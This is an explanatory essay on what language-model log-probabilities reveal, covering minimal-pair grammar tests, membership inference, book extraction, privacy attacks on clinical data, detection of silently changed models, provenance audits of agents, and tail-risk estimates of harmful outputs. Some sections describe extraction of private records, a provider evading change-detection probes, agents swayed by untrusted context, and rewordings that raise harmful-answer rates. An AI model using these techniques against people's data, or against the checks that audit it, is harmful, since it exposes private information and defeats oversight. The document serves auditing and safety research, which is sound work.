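Comparing the probabilities of two sentences can give a different result from asking a model which one is correct, and a study of Ukrainian shows why. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) scored 19 open-weight models on 1,444 minimal pairs. Standard Ukrainian uses a special form of a name when addressing someone, and the models gave a higher probability to the wrong form in about 85% of the pairs testing this. When asked, the instruction-tuned version of Lapa, a model adapted to Ukrainian, chose the right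 sentence in 98.6% of all pairs, making about 20 errors. Yet it gave a higher probability to the wrong form of address in over 120 pairs, so it could evidently identify the standard form while still predicting that people would write the other one.

Babarytskyi and colleagues also asked every question twice, swapping the order of the sentences the second time. Ten of the 19 models favoured the same letter both times in more than 95% of pairs. They conclude that such a model's accuracy on these questions measures only its preference for a position. That seems mistaken, because they average the log-probability margins from the two orders, which largely cancels such a preference. Suppose a model favours the right sentence by 3.5 when that sentence is option A, but favours the wrong sentence by 2.5 when the order is swapped. It picks A both times, but the average margin is 0.5 in favour of the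 right sentence.

The base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% on these averages, even though it chose the same sentence in both orders only 19% of the time. Its score would have been about 60% from the letters alone. So log-probabilities are valuable even when a researcher asks the model a question, and a top-k list is enough for this purpose.

### Surprisal on a rating scale

Katz extends minimal pairs from two options to a scale. Katz prompts the model for a rating, such as how strongly a statement expresses cause and effect from 1 to 5, and ends the prompt just before the number. Plotting the surprisal of each possible number gives a curve. Its lowest point is the model's preferred rating, and a flat curve means the model is uncertain. For "Students who study more tend to get better grades", which describes a correlation, the lowest points tended to fall in the middle of the scale.

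Katz tested four Qwen2.5 models on 100 statements, 37 of them causal. The instruction-tuned 14B model put 89% of the statements on the correct side of the scale, compared with 77% when choosing between two labels such as "True" and "False". Calling every statement non-causal would have scored 63%.

The results depended heavily on the scale. In 30 pairs of figurative and literal passages, the 14B base model rated the figurative one higher 95% of the time on a five-point scale but only 70% on a nine-point one. This test uses only the lowest point of each curve and counts ties as failures, so a probability-weighted rating might have done better. A steep curve also doesn't guarantee a correct rating. The smallest model rated a software "bug" as not at all technological, with little uncertainty.

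A list of the 20 most likely tokens can include all nine ratings, but other tokens may push the least likely ratings off it. Prompt scoring, or an API that accepts a list of tokens to score, would return the probabilities of all nine.

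## Testing what a model was trained on

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text, so log-probabilities can also give evidence of what the model was trained on. Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so writers want this evidence to check for their books, patients for their records, and researchers for benchmark questions.

### Membership, contamination, memorisation and extractability

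Membership means that a text was in the training data, and contamination means that the training data included benchmark questions or answers. Memorisation is a stronger claim than membership, because it means that the model's weights hold the text in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it. A text is extractable if a user can get the model to write it out.

A model can train on a text without memorising it. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of continuing word for word. These covered 91% of the Harry Potter book but 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*.

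Reproducing a passage also does not prove that a model was trained on a particular book. Phi 4's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but the model could reproduce four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, for instance from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, and were probably in its training data from other sources.

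### Three likelihood tests

A membership inference test gives each text a score and labels it a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared five such tests, including these three.

The loss test uses the average log-probability per token. Its weakness is that some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard software licence scores higher than a poem full of rare words, even if the model was trained on the poem and not on that copy of the licence.

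A reference test corrects for this by subtracting the text's score under a second model that was not trained on it. If the poem averages −2.0 in the model under test and −2.6 in the reference model, the difference of 0.6 suggests that the poem was in the tested model's training data. If the licence averages −0.3 in both, the difference is zero.

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, usually the lowest 20%. The idea is that a text the model wasn't trained on will contain a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability, such as an unfamiliar name. Suppose two ten-token texts each have eight tokens with a log-probability of −0.5. The other two are −6 and −7 in the first text, and −3 and −4 in the second. The averages over all ten tokens are −1.7 and −1.1, but the Min-K% scores are −6.5 and −3.5, which are much further apart.

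All three tests need prompt scoring. A later version, Min-K%++, also needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that closed models such as GPT-3 don't provide these probabilities.

### Why early successes were misleading

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% and reported an average AUROC of 0.72 on its benchmark, WikiMIA. The benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members, so the two groups also differ in subject matter and vocabulary. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier by Das and colleagues that used only the words in each article, without using the language model. It correctly identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members,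 far better than any membership test on the same benchmark.

Duan and colleagues measured how much the dates matter. They tested Pythia models, whose training data is public, first on Wikipedia articles held out from the same collection and then on articles written from August 2023 onwards. These are the AUROCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
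|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

When the articles outside the training data were newer than those in it, the tests mostly detected an article's age. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code when the texts inside and outside the training data came from the same period.

Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. A model is trained on most texts only about once, among billions of others, so each text has little effect on it. Non-members also overlap with members, because separate documents share quotations and stock phrases. In the held-out Wikipedia articles, over 30% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

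Wang and colleagues found a cleaner way to choose non-members. Developers usually shuffle training data, so the texts used just before and just after a given point in training come from the same distribution. The researchers tested the model as it stood at that point, with the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members, so they didn't have to match the two sets themselves. None of six published tests did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

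### What one document leaves behind

Those results could mean that the tests were weak or that there was little to find. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tried a much stronger attack, LiRA, which uses many reference models, some trained on a given text and some not. The attacker checks which group's scores for that text better match the target model's score.

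They trained over 4,000 models and used 128 as references for each attack. Even so, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with each text used once. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion. Training a 44-million-parameter model on half as many texts, twice each, raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace of a single document more directly. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a public recipe, with the chosen documents inserted. The developer's original run used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it provided a nearly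 ideal reference model.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document in each pair inserted once. Insertion raised a document's average log-probability by 0.022 per token compared with its partner, about a 2% rise in the typical token's probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real, but documents vary so much that it rarely shows whether a particular document was trained on. The table shows how much the results depend on the reference model. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting training on a whole collection, at the 5% significance level.

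| Reference model | AUROC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None, loss test | 0.519 | Not reported |
| None, best test | 0.566 | Not reported |
| The model before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original run | 0.767 | 13 |

The test had an AUROC of 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of texts the model wasn't trained on, it caught only 3.8% of the texts it was trained on. If an investigator screened 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag 998.

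Adjusting for the noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the share caught from 3.8% to 31.4%. Repetition also helped. The test caught 79% of scientific papers that were inserted eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained in the assistant version.

### From one document to a collection

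Small effects add up over many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had already reported success by combining scores from many paragraphs. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 pairs were enough with the best reference model.

A test on 13 articles could still give the wrong answer in a lawsuit. Scientific papers made up about 90% of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted, and they made other scientific papers more probable too. Papers that were never inserted gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that insertion itself added. When the researchers compared 13 of these papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials, and adding more papers would not have corrected the error.

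A publisher would therefore need comparable texts that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts. It would also need a good reference model, but outsiders can't make one by retraining a closed model with some of its data left out.

### The order of a benchmark's questions

Testing for a benchmark can avoid both problems. The order of questions in a published file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. If the model gives the published order a clearly higher probability than shuffled versions, it was probably trained on the file. The shuffled versions take the place of non-members, and the test needs no reference model.

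Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. In the simplest version, a researcher scores the published order and, say, 99 random orders. If the published order is the most probable of the 100, the p-value is 0.01. Reaching a much smaller p-value this way would take an impractical number of shuffles, so they also developed a second version:

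1. Divide the benchmark into groups of neighbouring questions, for example 50 groups.
2. Compute the log-probability of each group in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each group several times and average the log-probabilities.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's score, and test whether the differences are above zero overall.

To check the method, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten small benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection began to be reliable at about four copies.

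They then tested LLaMA 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. Because they made about 30 comparisons, one result that low is only borderline significant.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and found more signs of contamination. It flagged several benchmarks, including XQuAD, for the instruction-tuned 7B versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. But the test is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. XQuAD lists several questions about each passage together, which could make the published order more probable even to a model that has never seen it. The Gemma base model wasn't flagged, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

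The test also detects contamination only if training raised the probability of the benchmark's published order. A developer could train on reworded questions, or on the same questions in a different order, without having this effect. Text-only checks, which ask a model to complete a benchmark question from its opening words, don't depend on the order, but they only work if the model has memorised the question more strongly, and they give no guaranteed limit on false positives.

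### The probability of reproducing a book

In copyright cases, it often matters less whether a model saw a book than whether it can reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues calculate the chance of this passage by passage:

1. Take 100 tokens from the book and treat the first 50 as the prompt.
2. Run the model once over all 100, and record the log-probability of each of the last 50 tokens.
3. Add up the 50 log-probabilities and take the exponential, which gives the chance that the model would write those 50 tokens exactly.
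4. Move forward 10 characters and repeat to the end of the book.

They assume that the software samples from the 40 most likely tokens at temperature 1, and rescale the probabilities to match. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, LLaMA 1 30B had a 0.352 probability of producing the exact text, so someone repeating the prompt would need 2.84 tries on average (1/0.352). This probability is very high for 50 tokens, because it requires an average of about 98% per token. At 90% per token, it would be only 0.5%.

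Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. To see whether unmemorised text could reach that level by chance, they tested Llama models on books published after training ended. In one novel from 2025, no passage had a probability as high as one in 10¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very cautious and probably misses some memorised text.

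The study tested 14 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Pythia, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Phi, on 200 books. Half the books were a random sample from Books3. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. The table shows how much of two books each model could reproduce, in 50-token pieces, at three levels of probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
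|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on both books. Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions that averages don't show. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

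These results help both sides in court. If a model contains a book, a court might treat the model itself as an infringing copy. But because the extent of memorisation varies so much from book to book, authors will find it harder to sue as a single class.

### Copies with small changes

A copy that differs by one comma fails the exact test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to passages with a few changed tokens. Adding up the probabilities of every variant is impossible, because replacing at most two of 50 tokens already allows over a trillion versions. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate of a 0.1% probability takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

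Their solution is to follow only the most promising continuations. At each step, the program extends each of 20 partial texts with its 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the best 20. After 50 tokens, it adds up the probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound because it can miss some qualifying variants but never includes any that don't qualify. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

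LLaMA 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. It had a 14.8% chance of writing one slightly altered version and a 6.7% chance of writing another, so its total chance of writing the passage exactly or nearly exactly was at least 35.8%. Counting slightly altered versions also raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, it raised the probability from zero to over 85%.

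### What outsiders can prove about a closed model

Text-only extraction works on any model people can prompt. A researcher might supply the start of a passage found online, or ask the model to repeat one word endlessly and wait until it produces other text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) notes that researchers have obtained emails, code and long passages of training data from models with only text access.

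If a closed model writes out a long, distinctive passage that wasn't in the prompt, that is strong evidence of memorisation, and log-probabilities would add little. They matter more when the passage does not appear, because the model may not have memorised it, the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the output, or the researcher may have stopped too soon. A passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 overlapping passages on Cooper and colleagues' method, so a full search at that rate would take about 81 million requests, compared with 27,000 using prompt scoring.

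| Test | Access needed | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of one document | Prompt scoring, ideally with a reference model | Weak evidence of training on it | Very little |
| Order of benchmark questions | Prompt scoring | Training on the published file, if its order is arbitrary | The file probably did not appear many times |
| Probability of a passage | Prompt scoring | Memorisation of the passage | The model is unlikely to continue that prompt word for word |
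| Text-only extraction | Text | Memorisation of the passage | Very little without thousands of attempts |

OpenAI does not offer prompt scoring for its chat models, so outsiders can't run the first three tests on those models directly and mostly use open-weight models. A top-k list allows a slow workaround for the third test. The researcher sends the prompt, looks up the passage's next token in the list, adds that token to the prompt and repeats the process, which takes 50 requests per passage. This fails if a token is missing from the list, and a chat model may comment on the passage instead of continuing it.

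### The risk to private training data

Log-probabilities can also help someone find private information. If a clinic trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, showing that a person's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis. An attacker who has most of a record could also guess the missing part, such as a date of birth, by checking which candidate the model gives the highest probability.

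*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested an attack that focuses on low-confidence tokens, using a set of clinical notes called Asclepius. The AUROC was 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.774 for the 70B version. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 12.4% of training examples for the smaller model and 6.6% for the larger one, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary reference test on the larger model. Even these low detection rates might be useful to an attacker who can check a few names by other means.

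A text's risk of membership inference does not determine its risk of extraction. Suppose training raises the probability of a private note from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. A reference test would easily detect the change, but no one could extract the note by sampling. A famous speech might have a probability of 0.50 with or without a particular copy in the training data, so a test could not tell whether that copy was included, even though the model would produce the speech half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that neither risk limits the other in general. Hayes and colleagues likewise found no correlation between the two kinds of attack in their experiments.

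Liu and colleagues also studied how extraction risk depends on m, the number of log-probabilities an API returns. They assume a worst-case attacker who can adjust the temperature and the number of candidate tokens at every step. A token that ranks third can never have a probability above 1/3, since two others are at least as likely, but the right settings can bring it close to 1/3. Multiplying these limits over a whole passage gives an upper bound on the chance of extracting it. A smaller m lowers the bound because they assume the attacker can make this adjustment only for tokens that the API lists.

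They simulated these limits on open-weight models, trying to extract passages from books. At first, 20% of the passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the reduction came from instruction tuning and extra training against word-for-word copying, which together cut the share to 0.4%. Limiting m as well cut it to 0.03%.

These percentages overstate the practical danger, because "extractable" here means recoverable within 2³² (about 4.3 billion) attempts. The attacker would also have to know the rank of each correct token in advance. However, limiting log-probabilities does not protect the passages most at risk. If every token of a passage is the one the model rates most likely, anyone who can set the temperature to 0 will get the whole passage as plain text in one attempt.

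## Auditing a deployed model through its output probabilities

People who use a model through an API may want to check that the provider is still serving the same model, or find out why the model gave a particular answer. Log-probabilities make checking for a change of model very cheap, although a newer method does almost as well with text alone. Log-probabilities are harder to replace when explaining an answer, but most of the measurements need prompt scoring, so researchers have made them mainly on open-weight models.

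### Detecting a changed model

A provider can alter a model without telling anyone. It might store the weights less precisely to save money, switch to a smaller model at busy times, or edit the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. In 2025 the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other.

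Chauvin and colleagues developed a test for such changes called logprob tracking:

1. Send the prompt "x" ten times, asking for one token of output and the top-k log-probabilities.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each set of ten.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random sets of ten, recalculate the difference, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

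Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first set and −0.54, −1.12 and −3.15 in the second. The average absolute difference is 0.09. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a difference at least that large, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed. The shuffling accounts for the usual variation between identical requests.

A short prompt can be enough to detect a change to a model because most changes, including fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, affect all of the model's weights. Lengthening the prompt to 33 tokens raised the AUROC by only about 0.01.

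Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. Some versions had extra fine-tuning, while others had noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The researchers compared the method with two text-based tests. One compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The AUROC measures how well each test separates altered models from unaltered ones.

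| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage on small changes. It detected the removal of one weight in 1,024 with an AUROC of at least 0.9. The algebra questions reached that level only when about one weight in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. In one small model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

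The difference in cost is clear. The yearly figures are for one round of requests an hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. A test compares ten rounds with ten earlier ones, so a user on this budget would need about ten hours to confirm a change.

The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Based on the monitoring times they list, the rate was about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year for companies serving open-weight models and 0.3 for OpenAI, Azure and xAI combined. They found none in OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

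These figures probably leave out many smaller changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if the average difference was above 1.0, which corresponds to tokens becoming about 2.7 times more or less likely. None of the 37 changes has been confirmed. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

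A provider could evade the test by recognising the prompt "x" and returning stored values, but users could switch to longer and more varied prompts. Refusing very short outputs would only raise the price, to about $1.70 for a year of monitoring if the minimum were 16 output tokens. A harder problem is that new hardware can trigger the test as well as new weights, so the test cannot identify the cause of a change.

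### A text-only test based on near-ties

Logprob tracking doesn't work on models whose APIs don't return log-probabilities, such as Anthropic's. In 2025, faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and proposes a test that needs only the model's text output.

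One method of detecting changes to a deployed model relies on prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, called border inputs. At temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest logit. If one token is clearly ahead, a small change to the model has no effect on the output. If two are tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the output varies from one request to the next. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one of the two tokens appears.

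The softmax function explains why this works best at low temperatures. Take two tokens whose logits differ by g. At temperature T, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)). If a change to the model moves the gap by a small amount d, p moves by about p(1 − p)d/T. A single sample has variance p(1 − p), so the squared signal divided by the variance is

p(1 − p)d² / T²

The table gives this ratio as a multiple of d².

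| Temperature | Tied tokens (g = 0) | One token ahead (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | Almost 0 |

Exact ties are common enough to find only because computers round logits. The researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each for reference, then three times each at every later check. Using several prompts limits false alarms, because an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token three times for one evenly tied prompt, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so for all five.

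This test had an AUROC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open-weight models, close to the accuracy of logprob tracking, and cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning, the new test's AUROC was still 0.87.

Log-probabilities save less money here than the yearly costs suggest. The $2.20 seems to cover a complete check of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking covers one request an hour. Ten log-probability requests an hour would cost about $1.40.

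The text-only test doesn't work everywhere. The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints and found at least one on 73% of them after 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. Including models that had to reason before answering raised this to 78% but used more tokens. The test failed completely on two endpoints where the host hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was hidden too.

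All 131 endpoints were fairly cheap, so the sample provides little evidence about leading closed models. Neither test is likely to work on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities, always uses hidden reasoning and does not let users set the temperature.

In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Public records confirm one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

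### Checking for a cheaper model or less reasoning

Both tests compare a model's outputs with its own earlier ones, so neither can detect that a provider served the wrong model from the start. For an open-weight model, a user can run a copy and compare its log-probabilities with the provider's. But a mismatch does not prove that the provider substituted a cheaper model, because different hardware or software can also cause one. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) says that most tests for closed models need reference answers from the official API. These answers are expensive to collect, and an auditor needs new ones after every update.

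A reseller can also serve the right model with less reasoning than the customer paid for. Zhang and colleagues test for this using text alone. They send the same puzzle at the paid level of reasoning and at a lower level, in random order, and see which answer is better. If the reseller has cut the paid request to the lower level, each answer is equally likely to win. The chance of seven straight wins for the paid level would then be 0.8%, so such a run is good evidence that the customer got the extra reasoning.

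The test certified 20 of 27 models, in some cases with only 14 requests. In a controlled trial, it wrongly certified 3.7% of services that had cut the reasoning. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model. But a failure does not prove cheating, because extra reasoning may not improve a model's answers to these puzzles enough for the test to detect.

### Tracing an answer to parts of the prompt

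Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that models' explanations of their answers often do not match how they reached them. Instead of asking a model why it gave an answer, an auditor can use context attribution, which means removing part of the prompt and measuring how much the log-probability of the same answer falls.

Suppose an assistant reads some notes and answers "Room 12". This answer has a probability of 0.90 with all the notes, but only 0.02 when one of them is removed. That is a fall of 3.8 in log-probability, so the assistant was relying heavily on that note. If the assistant had misread the note, a search for evidence supporting the answer would find nothing, but removing the note would still lower the answer's probability.

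Removing one sentence at a time is slow for long texts, and it can miss duplicates. If two notes both give the room number, removing either one changes little. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random groups of sentences instead:

1. Keep a random selection of the sentences and remove the rest.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer given only those sentences, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
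3. Repeat with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

In the example with duplicate notes, each note would get about half of their combined effect. The fitting method favours formulas in which most weights are zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of selections low, and in one example 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

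The method needs prompt scoring because it must measure the probability of the same fixed answer for every selection. Sampling is a poor substitute, since an answer of 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each would appear word for word about twice in ten billion samples. Someone with text-only access can still remove a passage and see whether the answer changes, but this misses any influence too weak to change the answer.

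Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based on changing a model's input are often misleading. One safeguard is to check whether the scores predict the effect of removing other groups of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this check, among others, to evaluate their method.

### Which sources an agent relies on

Context attribution can also show whether an agent is relying on information it should ignore. For example, an email agent sending a contract to Alice might see her address in a trusted directory and someone else's in an untrusted note. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks of this kind, each with eight removable pieces of context. They used the log-odds of the correct action's tokens to measure how changes to the context affected its score.

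One experiment tested four open-weight models by adding a statement that conflicted with the correct action and varying only the label that described the statement's source. The statement lowered the score by an average of 2.08 with a trusted label and 1.10 with an untrusted one, so the models discounted the untrusted source by only about half.

This influence usually did not change the models' actions. In a version with five models, switching the label on a conflicting statement changed the action in 5.4% of cases. The influence can matter more when good evidence is missing. In one task, a customer had approved two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3 4B chose two when given both pieces of information, four without the approval, and two again without either. The same pattern of right, wrong and right again appeared in 2.4% of comparisons.

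These changes in behaviour were visible in generated text, so others could repeat that part of the audit on closed models. Log-probabilities also revealed influences that left the action unchanged. In the tests with missing evidence, the size of the change in the log-probability score predicted which actions would differ, with an AUROC of 0.85.

Liao and colleagues could run only a weaker version of the scoring on closed models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned top-k log-probabilities but could not score a fixed action, and the other closed APIs they tried returned nothing usable. They therefore asked both GPT-4o models whether an action was supported, and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" with and without the unauthorised conflicting material. They expected larger shifts on tasks where this material had contributed more to the open-weight models' scores. GPT-4o mini did shift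 more on those tasks (3.69 against 2.98), but GPT-4o did not (1.41 against 1.45).

The GPT-4o result is hard to interpret. Asking a model about an action may be a poor way to measure the action's probability, or GPT-4o may be sensitive to different material from the open-weight models. Prompt scoring on GPT-4o itself would help distinguish these explanations.

### Estimating rare harmful outputs

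A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if people ask often enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When the software always chose the most likely token, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

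The model that judged these answers may have wrongly labeled some of them harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's result suggests that the real error rate was lower, at least for Olmo's answers, but even a very low rate matters with so many samples.

To reduce the sampling, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations. They sample answers from that version and correct for the difference, a technique known as importance sampling:

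estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(x) p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of samples, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not. Answer x has probability p(x) under the original model and q(x) under the unsafe one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 0.0001. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answers.

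The method matched ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. But the researchers made this comparison only for requests where ordinary sampling had found some harm, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below one in 10,000. They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the risk. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

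This method needs the log-probabilities of whole answers, as well as the model's weights to make the unsafe version. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only output probabilities and prefilling, which lets a user write the start of the model's reply. One of their existing techniques could help, because an auditor would need log-probabilities only for the opening tokens of each answer. The unsafe version generates those tokens and the original model finishes the answer, so the probabilities of the remaining tokens cancel out of the formula.

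Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability that any one of a large number of requests will produce a particular harmful output. They extrapolate from the ten requests most likely to produce it in a smaller sample, assuming that the highest log-probability moves towards zero by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time, so the forecast is about 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 requests and 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000. In their tests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

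*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides a rare event into a series of more likely stages. A one-in-a-million event might become six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method needs a score for how close each attempt came to the event, which a plain refusal does not provide.

### What needs activations or weights

Log-probabilities reveal little about how a model works internally. In Casper and colleagues' list of auditing techniques, access to probabilities adds only one to those available with text alone, which is using the probabilities to search for prompts that make the model fail. Most of the other ways of examining the model itself need deeper access:

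| Technique | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Using gradients to find prompts that make the model fail | Gradients |
| Changing the model's internal state to provoke failures | Weights and activations |
| Studying how the model represents information | Weights and activations |
| Training the model further to bring out hidden abilities | Fine-tuning |

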